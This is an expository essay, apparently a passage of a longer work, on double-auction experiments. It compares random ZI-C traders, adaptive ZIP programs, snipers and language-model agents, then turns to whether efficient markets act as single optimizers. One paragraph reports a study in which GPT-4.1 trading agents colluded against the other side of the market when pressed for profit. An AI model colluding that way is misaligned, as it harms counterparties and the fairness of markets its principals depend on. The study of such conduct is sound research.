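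Much of the disagreement over whether ZI-C prices converge is about what "converge" means. Gode and Sunder meant that prices at the end of a period are close to equilibrium. In Smith's experiments, convergence came to mean that after several periods nearly every trade in a period, including the first, takes place near one price. Gjerstad and Shachat illustrate the difference with an imaginary day on the Minneapolis wheat market, where the first buyer pays $624, the next $371 and the third $736, and so on until the last pays $514, close to equilibrium. Prices swing just as much the next day. Few wheat traders would say the price had converged, and anyone free to buy and resell could make money from the swings.

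### When supply and demand never run down

If the range of prices narrows only because traders leave, it should stop narrowing when no one leaves. Brewer and colleagues built a market to test this with both people and ZI-C programs.

The human traders were Caltech undergraduates, 16 to a session, who traded for two to three hours and earned about $30 each. Each had a private screen showing offers from the experimenter, rather than a card with a value or cost. The experimenter offered to buy units from buyers and sell units to sellers at stated prices. For example, a buyer offered 140 could buy a unit from another student for 70 and sell it to the experimenter for a profit of 70. Once someone used an offer, or after two minutes, the computer gave it to another buyer or seller, so the market always contained the same 16 values and 16 costs. The students did not know that offers were recycled,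 and the experimenters did not tell them when they changed the offers to create a new equilibrium price.

In the first session, the average price over the first 100 trades was 81.2, with a standard deviation of 9.2. By the last 93 of the 793 trades under the original offers, the average had fallen to 63.4 and the standard deviation to 2.5. ZI-C programs with the same values and costs made 1.56 million trades, and their prices had a standard deviation of 26 throughout. The table compares all six sets of values and costs. For people, it covers the last group of trades the paper reports under each set, which has between 38 and 93 trades.

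| Equilibrium price | People: average price (standard deviation) | ZI-C programs: average price (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 55–60 | 63.4 (2.5) | 78.3 (26) |
| 180–185 | 164.7 (6.4) | 176.8 (22) |
| 55–60, with higher top values | 75.9 (2.9) | 95.0 (41) |
| 180–185, with lower bottom costs | 172.5 (8.8) | 169.6 (31) |
| 80–85 | 104.2 (3.0) | 118.2 (41) |
| 205–210 | 197.4 (2.4) | 193.5 (32) |

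People's prices were far less scattered in all six cases, and their average was nearer the equilibrium price in five. In the sixth, people had made only 49 trades after the equilibrium price more than tripled, and their prices were still rising.

Recycling removes the Marshallian path. There is always a buyer with a value of 140 and a seller with a cost of 30, so the range of possible prices never shrinks, and each ZI-C price is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The auction rules and the no-loss rule still apply, but they are not enough to make prices converge. Brewer and colleagues conclude that people contribute something more, but their experiment does not identify what it is. The experiment also covers only prices, because units keep coming back and there is no fixed maximum surplus to measure efficiency against.

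This is also a good test of Othman's formula, which assumes a fixed pool of traders. For the first set of values and costs, the formula predicts an average price of about 76.5 if the ceiling on asks is 200, and about 83 if it is 300. The simulated average of 78.3 lies between the two, and all three are well above the equilibrium range of 55 to 60.

The students' prices settled, but not quite at the ordinary supply-and-demand equilibrium. The first and third markets in the table have the same equilibrium, yet prices ended near 63 in one and 76 in the other. Brewer and colleagues got a better fit by counting each value and cost as many times as it had appeared on someone's screen. A buyer with a high value tends to trade quickly, so that value soon returns and adds to demand again, which raises the calculated equilibrium. But they could make this calculation only after trading had ended, so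 it explains the prices but did not forecast them. The calculation also matches the ZI-C programs' average prices, which they call puzzling because those prices never settled.

Three sessions are a small sample. There is no serious doubt that prices converge when people trade in ordinary double auctions. Caltech's *Famous Economics Experiment Reproduced Thousands of Times* describes an analysis of 2,000 repetitions from around the world. There is much less evidence for markets without trading periods, but another small experiment, by Cliff and Preist (2001), also found that people's prices reached equilibrium.

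### Traders that adjust their prices

Cliff and Bruten did not only criticize ZI-C. They looked for the least that one would have to add to it, and proposed a program called ZIP, for "zero intelligence plus." A ZIP trader has a profit margin, which it adjusts after seeing other traders' quotes. It quotes

p = λ(1 + μ),

where λ is its value or cost and μ is its margin. A seller's margin is zero or more, and a buyer's is between −1 and zero, so the no-loss rule still holds. A seller with a cost of 50 and a margin of 0.6 asks 80.

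Cliff gives the rules for changing the margin. For a seller, they are as follows:

- If a trade takes place at or above the price the seller would have asked, the seller raises its margin, since it could have got more.
- If another seller accepts a bid at or below that price, the seller lowers its margin, provided it still has something to sell.
- If another seller asks that price or less and finds no buyer, the seller also lowers its margin, again provided it still has something to sell.

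Buyers follow the same rules in reverse. Each change is a small step from the trader's current price p toward a target price τ, which is the latest quote plus or minus a small random amount. The new margin is

μ_new = (p + Γ)/λ − 1,

where Γ = γΓ_old + (1 − γ)β(τ − p).

The learning rate β sets how much of the gap between its price and its target the trader tries to close. The momentum γ, between 0 and 1, blends the new step with the previous one, so that a single odd quote doesn't move the price too far. Suppose the seller asking 80 sees a trade at 90 and its target is 92. If β is 0.3, γ is 0.5 and there was no previous step, the blended step Γ is 0.5 × 0.3 × 12 = 1.8. The seller's next ask is 81.8, and its margin rises from 0.6 to 0.636.

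In the market with 10 buyers at 100 and 20 sellers at 50, these rules push the price down toward 50, unlike those of ZI-C. Sellers cut their margins when they see others trade below their own price or fail to sell at it, and buyers bid less when they see units selling at low prices. Cliff and Bruten found that ZIP traders reached equilibrium in markets where ZI-C traders had not, and that the ZIP traders' results were significantly closer to those of people.

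Prices among ZIP traders can also settle without trading periods. In *The effects of periodic and continuous market environments*, Chaggar, Noble and Cliff gave 22 ZIP traders the values and costs from Smith's first test and ran three versions of the market 500 times each. In one version, everyone got a new unit at the start of each day. In the other two, new units arrived at staggered times and the market never closed. Average prices settled around the $2.00 equilibrium in all three. In the markets that never closed, the typical distance from equilibrium fell by a factor of about ten. It was lower than in the daily market during the first week but leveled off somewhat higher. These results show that traders who adjust do not need a daily close to bring prices together. The experiment only roughly matches Brewer's, because units arrived on a schedule instead of returning the moment someone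 traded, and Smith's values and costs are symmetric.

Belief learning, the method used by the programs with a standard deviation of 1.74, asks more of a trader. From the recent record of quotes and trades, a seller estimates the chance that someone will accept each possible ask, then picks the ask with the highest expected profit, which is

(ask − cost) × chance of acceptance.

A seller with a cost of 50 might think an ask of 60 has a 90 percent chance of being accepted, an ask of 80 a 50 percent chance, and an ask of 95 a 10 percent chance. The expected profits are 9, 15 and 4.5, so it asks 80. Buyers choose their bids the same way. Each trader also quotes at a random time that depends on the profit it expects and how much of the period is left. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that this is far less than full strategic rationality, since no trader works out how its quotes will change what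 others do.

A belief learner still maximizes something at every quote, whereas a ZIP trader only moves its price a little in the direction that recent quotes suggest. The success of ZIP is therefore evidence that prices can settle without any trader calculating a best choice. Even these small adjustments take some design work, though. In a later paper on random traders, Cliff counts between eight and 60 parameters in ZIP, depending on the version. ZIP traders also have a rudimentary interest in larger profits, which ZI-C traders lack, and a memory that carries over between trades and between days.

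The market can hold some of that memory instead. Ladley regards the order books that steadied random traders' prices as a form of system memory. But an order book stores only quotes that nobody has yet accepted, so a ZI-C seller cannot learn from it that everyone else has been selling for less.

### What random orders explain about real prices

Models with random traders predict some features of real prices well, even though their prices do not settle. Othman used random traders to model prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay a dollar if some event happens. Each trader had a private belief about the event's probability and quoted random prices, never bidding above that belief or asking below it. The resulting prices resembled those in studies of real prediction markets, which tend to overprice unlikely events. The model produced these prices without the few expert traders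 whom economists had credited for the accuracy of such markets.

Cliff agrees that models of this kind can be very informative, citing J. Doyne Farmer's work on the London Stock Exchange. In one such model, traders place orders at random, and the rates at which orders arrive determine the statistical behavior of prices. With one free parameter, the model explained 96 percent of the variance across 11 stocks in the bid-ask spread (the gap between the best bid and the best ask) and 76 percent of the variance in the price diffusion rate, which measures how fast a stock's price wanders. It also gave a way to rescale the data so that the response of prices to new orders followed roughly the same curve for every stock.

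These figures show that order arrival rates predict much of the difference between stocks in spread and price movement, without any information about why people trade. They don't show that a stock's price is right, or that it will return to any particular level. The model has no private values or costs, so it has no equilibrium price to compare with the market price. The arrival rates also come from people's orders, so they can reflect traders' judgment, as when traders withdraw orders before bad news or place more when a stock looks cheap. The model's random orders then explain how the market turns those rates into spreads and price movements.

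## What happens when the traders are more capable

Gode and Sunder showed with random traders that a market can be efficient without capable traders. Researchers have also tested whether capable traders are enough to make a market efficient, using trading programs that out-earn their rivals and, more recently, language models.

### Programs that wait for a good price

In 1990 and 1991, the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico held a double auction tournament for computer programs. Brewer and Ratan (2017), in *The Double Auction Market and Inequality*, count 30 entries, half of them from economists and most of the rest from computer scientists and mathematicians. The organizers, Miller, Palmer and Rust, found that when the programs traded together, prices typically converged to equilibrium and allocations were nearly 100 percent efficient.

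The most profitable entry came from the economist Todd Kaplan. Rust, Miller and Palmer (1994), in *Characterizing effective trading strategies*, found that a simple rule of thumb did much better than programs that predicted prices, optimized explicitly or learned. Kaplan's program is known as a sniper because it waits while others bargain and then takes a good quote. In Brewer and Ratan's version, a sniper that wants to buy accepts the best ask if it is no higher than the unit's value and at least one of these conditions holds:

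- The gap between the best bid and the best ask is 10 or less.
- The ask is no higher than the lowest price of the previous period.
- The period is nearly over.

Snipers that want to sell follow the same rule in reverse. Suppose the best bid is 42 and the best ask is 64. A buying sniper with a value of 100 could buy at once and gain 36, but it waits. If a seller then cuts the ask to 50, the gap between bid and ask narrows to 8, and the sniper buys and gains 50.

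Brewer and Ratan put snipers and ZI-C programs in the same continuous double auction, with 20 buyers, 20 sellers and three units each. Both kinds of program obeyed the no-loss rule. The table shows each mix's average efficiency over 10,000 simulated periods in the first of their two markets.

| Share of snipers | Mean efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 98.2% |
| 20% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 91.0% |
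| 50% | 76.5% |
| 70% | 45.1% |
| 90% | 14.6% |
| 95% | 7.4% |

A few snipers do little harm because the random traders keep posting quotes. But snipers only accept quotes, so two snipers cannot trade with each other. When 95 percent of the traders are snipers, only one buyer and one seller post quotes. Each can trade three units, so at most six trades are possible, while the efficient number is 40 or 41. Even with the best possible partners, those six trades would create only 17 percent of the available surplus.

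When half the traders are snipers, a sniper selling at a cost of 50 and a sniper buying at a value of 450 could create a surplus of 400 by trading, but neither will name a price. By the end of the period, the random buyers have usually bought their best units and have only their third left to buy, which is worth 200 or less to them. The snipers that still have units to sell can then sell only to these buyers.

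The average price stayed between 249 and 251 in every mix of traders, close to the equilibrium price of 250, even when the market wasted more than 90 percent of the surplus.

Snipers did well while they were rare. Once they made up 20 percent or more of this market, they earned less than the random traders, who benefited from the snipers' rush to trade at the end. Snipers still made more profit per completed trade than random traders until about half the market was sniping, but that measure leaves out the trades they missed.

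Brewer and Ratan conclude that Gode and Sunder's view of human abilities as "second-order" does not extend to markets with many snipers. Their programs are not very intelligent, but they show how much a change of strategy can matter when the rules stay the same. The no-loss rule can block a bad trade, but traders may still choose not to post quotes.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading* describes a simulated stock market in which, whatever the others did, each trader gained by using technical rules, which forecast prices from past patterns. But when everyone used them, all the traders earned less than if no one had.

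Even the ranking of strategies depends on the market. In *Methods Matter*, Cliff and Rollins (2020) tested a program that always quotes its own value or cost. It can still profit, because a buyer who bids 100 when the best ask is 60 pays only 60. In their more realistic tests, this program consistently earned more than two well-known adaptive ones. In their previous study, the winner changed in three of four contests between trading programs when the simulator let programs act in parallel instead of taking turns.

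### Language models in Smith's market

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, gave GPT-4 agents the values and costs from Smith's first test. The agents made five or six trades in each of five periods, close to the predicted six, but prices did not settle steadily. The scatter of prices was 4.2 percent in the first period, 20 percent in the second and 2.7 percent in the last. Jia and Yuan concluded that language models could not adapt as people do, but one session is weak evidence for that.

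Struski and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran it ten times with each model. Each market had 22 copies of one model, 11 as buyers and 11 as sellers, and ran for five rounds.

Each round lasted up to 300 turns, and the computer picked an agent at random for each turn. The agent could accept the best quote on the other side, improve on the best quote on its own side, or do nothing. It received its own value or cost, a record of every earlier quote and trade, and instructions to maximize profit.

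| Traders | Trades per round | Efficiency in rounds 1 to 5 | Price scatter in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5–6.2 | 79%, 86%, 89%, 89%, 91% | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3–5.4 | 83%, 70%, 66%, 58%, 72% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2–3.8 | 47%, 59%, 56%, 36%, 67% | 15.6% |
| Smith's students | 5–7 | 100% in round 5 | 3.5% |

Only the GPT-5.4 mini market improved steadily, and its last-round prices were still about three times as scattered as the students'. The larger GPT model never captured more than 67 percent of the surplus.

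The main cause was haggling, since most new quotes beat the old ones by a single cent. This keeps as much profit as possible for the agent but uses up a turn. Six trades in 300 turns leaves an average of 50 turns per trade, in which one-cent steps can close a gap of only 50 cents. GPT-5.4 agents nearly always waited until the gap had almost vanished before accepting a quote, so many rounds ended with profitable trades still undone. The instructions mentioned a cap on the number of orders but did not specify it.

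GPT-5.4 mini's buyers made larger concessions than its sellers. More than 90 percent of the sellers' improvements were one cent, but nearly 40 percent of the buyers' were more than 25 cents. The buyers also accepted asks when the gap was still about 25 cents on average, so deals closed even though the sellers conceded little at a time.

Haggling doesn't explain all of the results. Gemini's agents accepted quotes across gaps of about 50 cents, wider than either GPT model's agents did, yet they completed fewer trades than GPT-5.4 mini's. GPT-5.4's agents were also sometimes oddly generous. After one side had opened the bidding, the first agent to quote on the other side almost always named its own value or cost, which left it no profit and no room to improve its offer.

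Struski and colleagues accept that more turns might have allowed more trades, but reply that a slow market loses surplus while it converges. They also caution against concluding that larger models trade worse, since they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. The comparison also covers only two models from one company, which is not enough to settle the question.

Capable traders might also cooperate against the other side of the market. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), GPT-4.1 agents traded for 30 rounds in a market of five buyers and five sellers. They colluded sooner and more strongly when pressed to make more profit. Struski and colleagues question how researchers identify collusion in such markets. High prices and one-cent price cuts would be suspicious if independent agents reliably reached equilibrium, but the agents in their own study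 often did not.

### One market under five sets of rules

In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) kept the traders the same and changed the rules. He used the eight-trader market from the earlier sections and four 2025 models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played ten markets of five periods under each set of rules.

In the call market, everyone submitted one sealed quote. In two posted-price markets, one side named prices and the other side chose among them. In the continuous double auction, agents arrived one at a time in random order and could accept a quote, post one or pass. In bilateral bargaining, the computer paired buyers with sellers at random, and each made one proposal.

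| Rules | Mean efficiency | Least efficient model | Most efficient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 63.8% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 100% |
| Continuous double auction | 71.5% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 35.2% | GPT-5, 89.1% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 54.8% | GPT-5, 74.8% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.1% | GPT-5, 85.8% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 33.2% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81.0% |

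Traders in the call market can bargain fairly hard without much loss, since missing the trade between the buyer at 70 and the seller at 65 loses only 4 percent of the surplus. The clearing rule also matches buyers with sellers, so no agent has to decide whether to accept a quote or wait for a better one.

Agents in the continuous auction did have to decide. They made 2.42 trades per period, almost as many as the 2.55 in the call market, but captured much less of the surplus, so most of the difference in surplus came from who traded rather than the number of trades. Chupilkin also found that they bid further below their values and asked further above their costs than agents in the call market.

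When the computer pairs traders at random for bilateral bargaining, expected efficiency is only 84 percent even if every profitable pair trades, because some buyers with high values meet sellers with high costs. Gemini's agents came close to that limit, at 81 percent. Claude Sonnet's agents reached only 33 percent, so they missed many trades that were available to them. Bargaining was the least efficient of the five sets of rules, yet it produced prices closest to equilibrium.

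The rules also changed how buyers and sellers split the surplus. Buyers got 83.7 percent of it when sellers posted prices, but only 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. The agents that posted prices made such generous offers that most of the surplus went to the other side.

Aldridge concludes from the 1993 experiment that market structure mostly determines the outcome, and expects rules to matter even more when the traders are opaque software. Chupilkin's results support this only in part. The average for the best set of rules was 32 points higher than for the worst. Averaged over all five sets of rules, the best model beat the worst by 24 points, and in the continuous auction alone by 54. No model was best under every set of rules, so neither the rules nor the model alone would have been enough to predict the result.

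### Knowing more about the other traders

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested whether better information helps. They ran sealed double auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one quote. Ten models took part, some more recent than Chupilkin's. In one version, the agents knew their own value or cost and how the buyers and sellers ranked. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

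| Model | Efficiency with rankings | Efficiency with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The extra information hardly affected the matching. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs formed by ranking the quotes could have created more than 99 percent of the maximum surplus, but many of those pairs failed to agree on a price. Knowing exact values led sellers to ask for more in every model and buyers to offer less in all but one. Suppose a buyer will pay up to 100, a seller will accept as little as 30, and each knows the other's limit. If the seller asks 85 and the buyer bids 45, they don't trade, because each is trying to take 55 of the 70 available.

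Random traders would ignore the information, so it could not hurt them. The language models could use it, and this made them worse off as a group. But Erdogan and colleagues did not let the models revise their quotes, and a second round might have recovered many of the lost trades.

### Random and language-model traders under the same rules

The 98.7 percent efficiency that ZI-C programs achieved in 1993 doesn't show that random traders do better than Chupilkin's agents, because the rules were too different. Gode and Sunder's programs could quote repeatedly for 30 seconds, whereas Chupilkin's agents arrived once per period in the continuous auction. When LiCalzi and colleagues gave 40 random traders one turn each, efficiency was only 44 percent. That market had different values and costs, but it is a closer comparison for Chupilkin's 71.5 percent.

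Struski and colleagues' agents had more turns, about 14 each per round, but Sunder and Tan's random traders, who reached 96.8 percent, had up to 250 each. Struski and colleagues told their agents not to trade at a loss, but the market did not stop them. ZI-U programs would be the wrong baseline for these agents, because they would eventually waste the entire surplus in Smith's market. Chupilkin's software enforced the no-loss rule by lowering any bid above value and raising any ask below cost, so his agents are closer to ZI-C programs in this respect.

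The expected performance of ZI-C programs can be calculated for two of Chupilkin's markets. In bilateral bargaining, each pair has a single round, and the earlier formula for a lone buyer and seller gives the pair's chance of agreeing if the ceiling on asks replaces the 1. The expected result is that chance times the pair's surplus, averaged over the possible pairings. The calculation for the call market is similar but has to account for how all eight quotes rank.

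| Rules | Language models | ZI-C, asks up to 200 | ZI-C, asks up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 88.6% | About 17% | About 34% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 56.4% | About 7% | About 18% |

The language models do far better, even when a lower ceiling removes the most useless asks.

In *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets*, Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub (2026) tested both kinds of trader under identical rules. They simulated ten households selling solar power and ten buying it in a repeated call market. Buyers could always get power from the utility at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and sellers could always sell to it at 10 cents, so any price in between was better for both. Random bidders drew their prices from that range, so they also obeyed the no-loss rule.

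GPT-5 mini agents traded more power than random bidders from the start. A simple learning program, which mostly repeated whatever price had paid best so far, caught up with the language model after about 40 of the 100 rounds, but the random bidders never did. Their lower trading volume is roughly what one would expect from chance. If each household trades the same amount, ten random bids and ten random asks from the same range produce five trades on average, half the possible number.

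The learning program lost its advantage when Lotfi and colleagues raised both utility prices by 7 cents without letting it learn again. It kept bidding at its old prices and did worse than the random bidders, who drew their bids from the new range. The language model, whose prompt included the utility prices, did about as well as before.

In the market made up only of language models, however, the price rose from about 14 cents to 18 and was still rising at the end. Buyers' savings fell from 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to 2. The agents kept trading about as much power, so the higher price shifted surplus from buyers to sellers and left the total about the same.

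This is good evidence that language models can beat random traders when each gets one quote per round. It is weaker evidence about whether the right traders end up trading, because all the buyers had the same value and all the sellers the same cost, so no trader could displace a better one. *BLAST* (2026), a study of simulated auctions for radio spectrum, compared language models with fixed formulas rather than with random bids. The language models were more efficient in second-price auctions, at 64.9 percent against 55.4 percent, but the results across auction types were mixed.

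### Why capable traders are not sufficient

Struski and colleagues' GPT-5.4 market shows that capable traders do not guarantee efficiency, at least within 300 turns. The agents could read the whole trading history and were told to maximize profit, yet they captured an average of 53 percent of the surplus over five rounds. This counterexample holds without a random baseline, but one would be needed to show that less capable traders would have done better in the same market. No one has yet run ZI-C programs under those rules.

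Capability isn't enough to make a market work well, but it still helps, and it helps most when traders get only one turn to quote. When they get many turns, traders who habitually hold out for better prices can hurt the market more than bad quotes do.

The mix of traders may also matter. Struski and colleagues' markets contained copies of a single model, so if one agent tended to wait, the others were likely to wait too. In the Santa Fe tournament, Kaplan's program traded among many programs that were willing to post quotes. But variety does not always help. When Erdogan and colleagues paired different models in their auctions, revealing exact values still reduced efficiency in all six combinations, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

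## Whether an efficient market is a single optimizer

Under the rules of the 1993 experiment, ZI-C programs captured nearly all the surplus available in their markets. An optimizer that maximized surplus would have done about as well. The best argument for calling such a market an optimizer is based on how its total surplus changes during trading.

### Climbing by random proposals

No ZI-C trade can reduce total surplus, so the total never falls during a trading period. A search method called hill climbing works in the same way. The program makes a random change to its current solution, keeps the change only if the score is no worse, and tries again. In the market, the random quotes supply the changes, and the no-loss rule blocks those that would reduce surplus.

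A hill-climbing program computes its score before and after each change, but nobody in the market computes the total surplus. Each trader only avoids its own losses, and the auction only compares bids with asks. Many trades that would raise the total also don't happen because random quotes often fail to cross, but given enough time, no surplus is lost this way.

In the earlier example of displacement, the total for the eight-trader market rises from 5 to 40 to 100. It stops there, 20 short of the maximum, because the only traders left are the buyer at 70 and the seller at 85, who cannot agree on a price. Without resale, a climb in this market can end in four places.

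| Traders left over | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 50, seller at 85 | 120 | 100% |
| Buyer at 70, seller at 85 | 100 | 83% |
| Buyer at 50, seller at 65 | 100 | 83% |
| Nobody | 85 | 71% |

The last three are local maxima, meaning that no permitted step improves on them although a better outcome exists. Which outcomes are local maxima depends on the permitted steps. Replacing the buyer at 50 with the buyer at 70 would raise the second outcome to 120. Resale allows that replacement, which is why traders who can retrade without limit always reach the best outcome.

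### Which total is rising

Surplus is a single number only because the experimenters measure everyone's gains in money and count each dollar equally. Suppose a dollar counts a times for the buyer and b times for the seller. A trade at price p then adds

a(v − p) + b(p − c).

The price cancels out only if a and b are equal, in which case the trade adds a multiple of v − c. Nothing in the auction sets a and b.

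Under the no-loss rule, neither v − p nor p − c is ever negative, so no ZI-C trade can lower this sum, whatever positive weights we choose. Since all of these weighted sums rise together, a rising total is no evidence that the market is maximizing any particular one. Different weights can also favor different final allocations. Suppose a buyer who values the good at 50 buys it for 45, displacing a buyer who values it at 70. The first buyer gains 5, and the second would have gained 25. This lowers the unweighted total, but if a dollar matters six times as much to the first buyer, it raises the weighted total, since 30 is more than 25.

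With two goods and no money, there may be no natural way to add up traders' gains. In the two-good economy that Gode and colleagues simulated, trading stopped close to the contract curve. Every point on that curve is efficient, meaning that no trader can gain without another losing, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one point to another.

### Becker's random shoppers

Gary Becker's 1962 model of consumers who choose at random gives a different argument for treating a crowd as an optimizer. In his model, the average of many random choices is exactly what one particular maximizer would choose.

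A consumer has w to spend on two goods, X at price p and Y at price q. She picks a random point on her budget line, which amounts to spending a random share α of her money on X and the rest on Y. She buys αw/p units of X. If every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average share is one half, and the average purchase is

w / 2p.

A consumer who maximizes √(xy), where x and y are her amounts of X and Y, also buys w/(2p) units of X. If she spends s on X and w − s on Y, xy equals s(w − s)/(pq), which is largest when s is half of w.

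With w = 100 and p = 2, the maximizer buys 25 units. A random consumer buys anything from 0 to 50 units, with a standard deviation of 14.4. The average over 1,200 random consumers is 25, with a standard error of 14.4/√1,200, or about 0.4. If the price doubles to 4, the maximizer's demand and the expected average both fall to 12.5, so an economist who saw only the averages could not tell the random consumers from the maximizer.

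*A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) shows that the shares can follow any distribution, not just a uniform one, because only the distribution's mean affects average demand. If the average share spent on X is 30 percent, average demand is the same as that of someone maximizing x^0.3 × y^0.7. The apparent taste for X is the mean of the random draws, and it stays fixed only if price changes don't alter their distribution.

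Becker also considered impulsive households that pick any basket they can afford, including ones that leave money unspent. With two goods, they spend on average a third of their money on each and keep a third. The physicist Jason Smith points out in *Gary Becker's emergent rational agents* (2015) that the share left unspent shrinks as the number of goods grows, because most affordable baskets then lie close to the budget limit. With 99 goods, the average household would keep only 1 percent.

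Ladley credits Becker's result to the market, which in effect makes the system as a whole rational. Strictly, the budget causes the result. A shopper with 100 to spend can buy at most 50 units at a price of 2 and 25 at a price of 4, so the higher price cuts average purchases however she chooses.

The crowd also resembles a single maximizer only in its averages. If each of Becker's shoppers wanted to maximize √(xy), a random basket would give her on average π/4, or 79 percent, of what she would get from the best basket, which the imaginary maximizer always chooses. Some shoppers would come home with almost nothing but X and others with almost nothing but Y. Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues (2015) distinguish a positive representative consumer, which has to match a group's demand, from a normative one, which can also be used to judge the group's welfare. Becker's crowd has only the positive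 kind, so we can't infer from its total demand how well its members are doing.

The economist Israel Kirzner raised a different objection the same year. According to an essay on Econlib, he argued that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone in it merely takes prices as given, so at least some participants must act purposefully. Becker's shoppers respond to prices that someone else has set. ZI-C programs do set prices, and their trades can be efficient without anyone acting purposefully. But Kirzner was right about prices, because theirs do not settle until the traders start adjusting them.

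### Why a group of maximizers may not act like one

Rational consumers do not, in general, resemble a single optimizer more closely than random ones do. The following two consumers each have 10 to spend, first at one pair of prices and then at another.

| | X costs 2, Y costs 1 | X costs 1, Y costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann buys | 5 X, 0 Y | 4 X, 3 Y |
| Ben buys | 3 X, 4 Y | 0 X, 5 Y |
| Together | 8 X, 4 Y | 4 X, 8 Y |

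Ann's choices are consistent. At the second prices she could have bought her first basket for 5, so she evidently prefers the second. She didn't buy the second basket at the first prices because it would have cost 11, more than she had. Ben's choices are consistent for the same reason in reverse, so each of them could be maximizing a fixed objective.

The couple's combined purchases could not come from a single optimizer. At the first prices, they spent 20 on 8 X and 4 Y when 4 X and 8 Y would have cost 16. At the second prices, they spent 20 on 4 X and 8 Y when 8 X and 4 Y would have cost 16. A single shopper who did this would be choosing each basket over the other.

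In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that ordinary maximizers can produce almost any pattern of total demand when there are at least as many consumers as goods. The pattern must change continuously with prices and depend only on relative prices, and what the group buys must be worth as much as what it sells, but individual rationality puts almost no other restriction on total demand.

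Economists nonetheless often model a whole economy as one representative consumer. Alan Kirman argued in 1992 that this practice has no plausible formal justification, even if every individual maximizes. He also argued that a group that behaves rationally need not have rational members. Ann and Ben are an example of the first point, and Becker's shoppers are an example of the second.

The exceptions are narrow. W. M. Gorman found that how a group divides its income has no effect on total demand only if all its members would spend an extra dollar in the same way. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that a representative agent can inherit the structure of the preferences of the people she represents only if each person's utility is linear in the allocation and the differences between people's tastes meet a further restriction.

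These conditions help explain why the arguments for calling a crowd an optimizer look so strong. In the laboratory double auction, the experimenter defines utility as linear in money. Becker's shoppers spend, on average, half of any extra dollar on X, so as a crowd they meet Gorman's condition. A crowd of random shoppers can therefore look more like one optimizer than a crowd of real optimizers with different tastes does.

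### An efficient market that a reseller can milk

Some writers instead test whether a system is an optimizer by asking whether an outsider can drain resources from it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes the classic victim, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader could charge this person a small amount for each swap to a preferred option until they are back with the option they started with. In a money-pump argument, someone ends up paying for what they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face.

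Efficiency does not protect a market against this kind of loss. In the eight-trader market, suppose these trades take place:

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 30 | 40 |
| 100 | 45 | 90 |
| 70 | 65 | 67 |

The right six people trade, the surplus is 120, and efficiency is 100 percent. But if the rules allow resale, a newcomer who has no use for the good could buy a unit for 40 from the seller whose cost is 30 and sell it for 90 to the buyer who values it at 100. The buyer with a value of 90 can still trade with the seller whose cost is 45, and the last pair can still trade too. The six traders end up with the same units as before, and efficiency is still 100 percent counting the reseller's profit, but the reseller now has 50 of the 120.

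If all three trades had taken place at 67, there would have been no gap to exploit. A single price gives this protection, but ZI-C programs do not produce one, and because they never learn, the opportunity returns every period. About 6 percent of the seller's random asks are 40 or lower, and 11 percent of the buyer's random bids are 90 or higher, so a reseller with no special skill could profit by waiting for such offers.

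Conversely, if all eight traders refuse every offer, no outsider can take any money from them, but their surplus is zero.

The reseller is still not quite money-pumping the ZI-C traders. As a group, they paid 50 to move a unit that they could have moved themselves, but the unit went from someone who valued it at 30 to someone who valued it at 100, so they are 20 better off than if it had not moved. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also never passes up a sure gain. The ZI-C market meets something like the first standard but fails the second.

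Without the no-loss rule, it would also fail the first. A ZI-U program that is free to retrade might sell its unit for 40 and buy it back for 160, leaving it with the same unit and 120 less in cash. A ZI-C program that values a unit at 70 never sells for less than 70 or buys for more than 70, so it cannot lose money by selling the unit and buying it back.

### Markets without a utility function

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used markets to argue that a system nobody can exploit need not behave as if it maximized a utility function, a score that ranks every outcome. This contradicts the conclusion of coherence arguments.

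He starts with a committee that orders pizza and must agree unanimously to any change. One of its two members cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. The committee will not swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, so no outsider can lead it through a cycle of trades.

No utility function fits this behavior. If either topping scored higher, the committee would give up the other for it. If pepperoni and mushroom scored the same, a one-cent bonus would make the committee switch either way. But someone vetoes the switch with or without the cent. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a preferential gap. In his example, a person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. Utility theory's completeness axiom rules out such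 gaps.

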